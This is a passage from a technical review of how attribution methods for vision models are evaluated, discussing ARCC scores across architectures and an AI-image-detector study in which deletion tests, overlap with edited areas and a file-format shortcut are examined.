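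How well an attribution method performs may not depend simply on whether the network is convolutional or a transformer. Domeniconi and colleagues also computed ARCC on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Of the ten unmodified methods, DeepLIFT had the highest score on VGG11 (0.54) and the lowest on the transformer Swin-Tiny (0.07). It also tied for the lowest on ConvNeXt-Tiny (0.14), which is convolutional but has a more recent design than VGG11. This comparison is valid only if ARCC is as reliable on photographs as on drawn shapes, which can't be confirmed because the photographs have no ground truth.

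### Edits in a large pretrained model

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* comes close to testing a known edit in a large pretrained vision model. Both of its detectors consist of a small trained network on top of the Perception Encoder, a pretrained transformer whose weights stay fixed. The test images are photographs in which a generative tool changed a marked area. For each attribution map, the researchers blurred the highlighted areas step by step and compared how much the detector's score fell with how much it fell for a random map.

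The first detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of its attribution maps did measurably better than a random map. For the second detector, 12 of 17 maps did measurably better than random. The detectors differed mainly in how the researchers had compressed the training images, so architecture cannot explain the difference in results. The study concludes that a ranking of attribution methods is a property of the detector, but its results show that the detector determines whether the methods can be ranked at all. They do not show that the order reverses between detectors, because the first detector produced no order to compare.

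The results for the second detector also depend on the measure. Overlap in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve for the marked area:

| Map | Fall in the score beyond a random map's | Overlap with the marked area |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (hides one part at a time) | 0.176 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | 0.11 |
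| Blob at the centre (no network) | 0.037 | 0.46 |
| Random map | 0 | 0.17 |

The first three maps highlight areas that affect the detector, but two of them overlap with the edit barely more than a random map does. The blob has the best overlap in the table, but its effect on the score was not reliably different from a random map's.

Low overlap does not necessarily mean that an attribution method is wrong, because the marked areas show where a photograph was edited, not what the detector used. The marks are also imprecise. In the median photograph, 17.5% of the changed area lay outside the part the tool was asked to edit. The detector recognised only 75 of these 200 photographs as edited, so in most of them the edit did not decide its answer. The blurring test is sensitive to how areas are deleted. On the first detector, filling them with an average colour instead of blurring them reversed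 the result for one family of methods.

The study also found that file format was a cue nobody had planted, since the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEG files. A detector trained on them reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9999, which fell to 0.7254 when the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP. The drop shows, without any attribution map, that the detector relied on file format. But no local edit could represent this cue, because compression affects the whole image.

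Label reassignment would give a clearer test of a local cue in such a model. The tester could keep the encoder fixed and train only the small network on top, which takes far less compute than training a transformer from scratch. If the encoder discards a faint edit, accuracy will stay near 50%, and the tester will need a stronger edit before comparing any maps.
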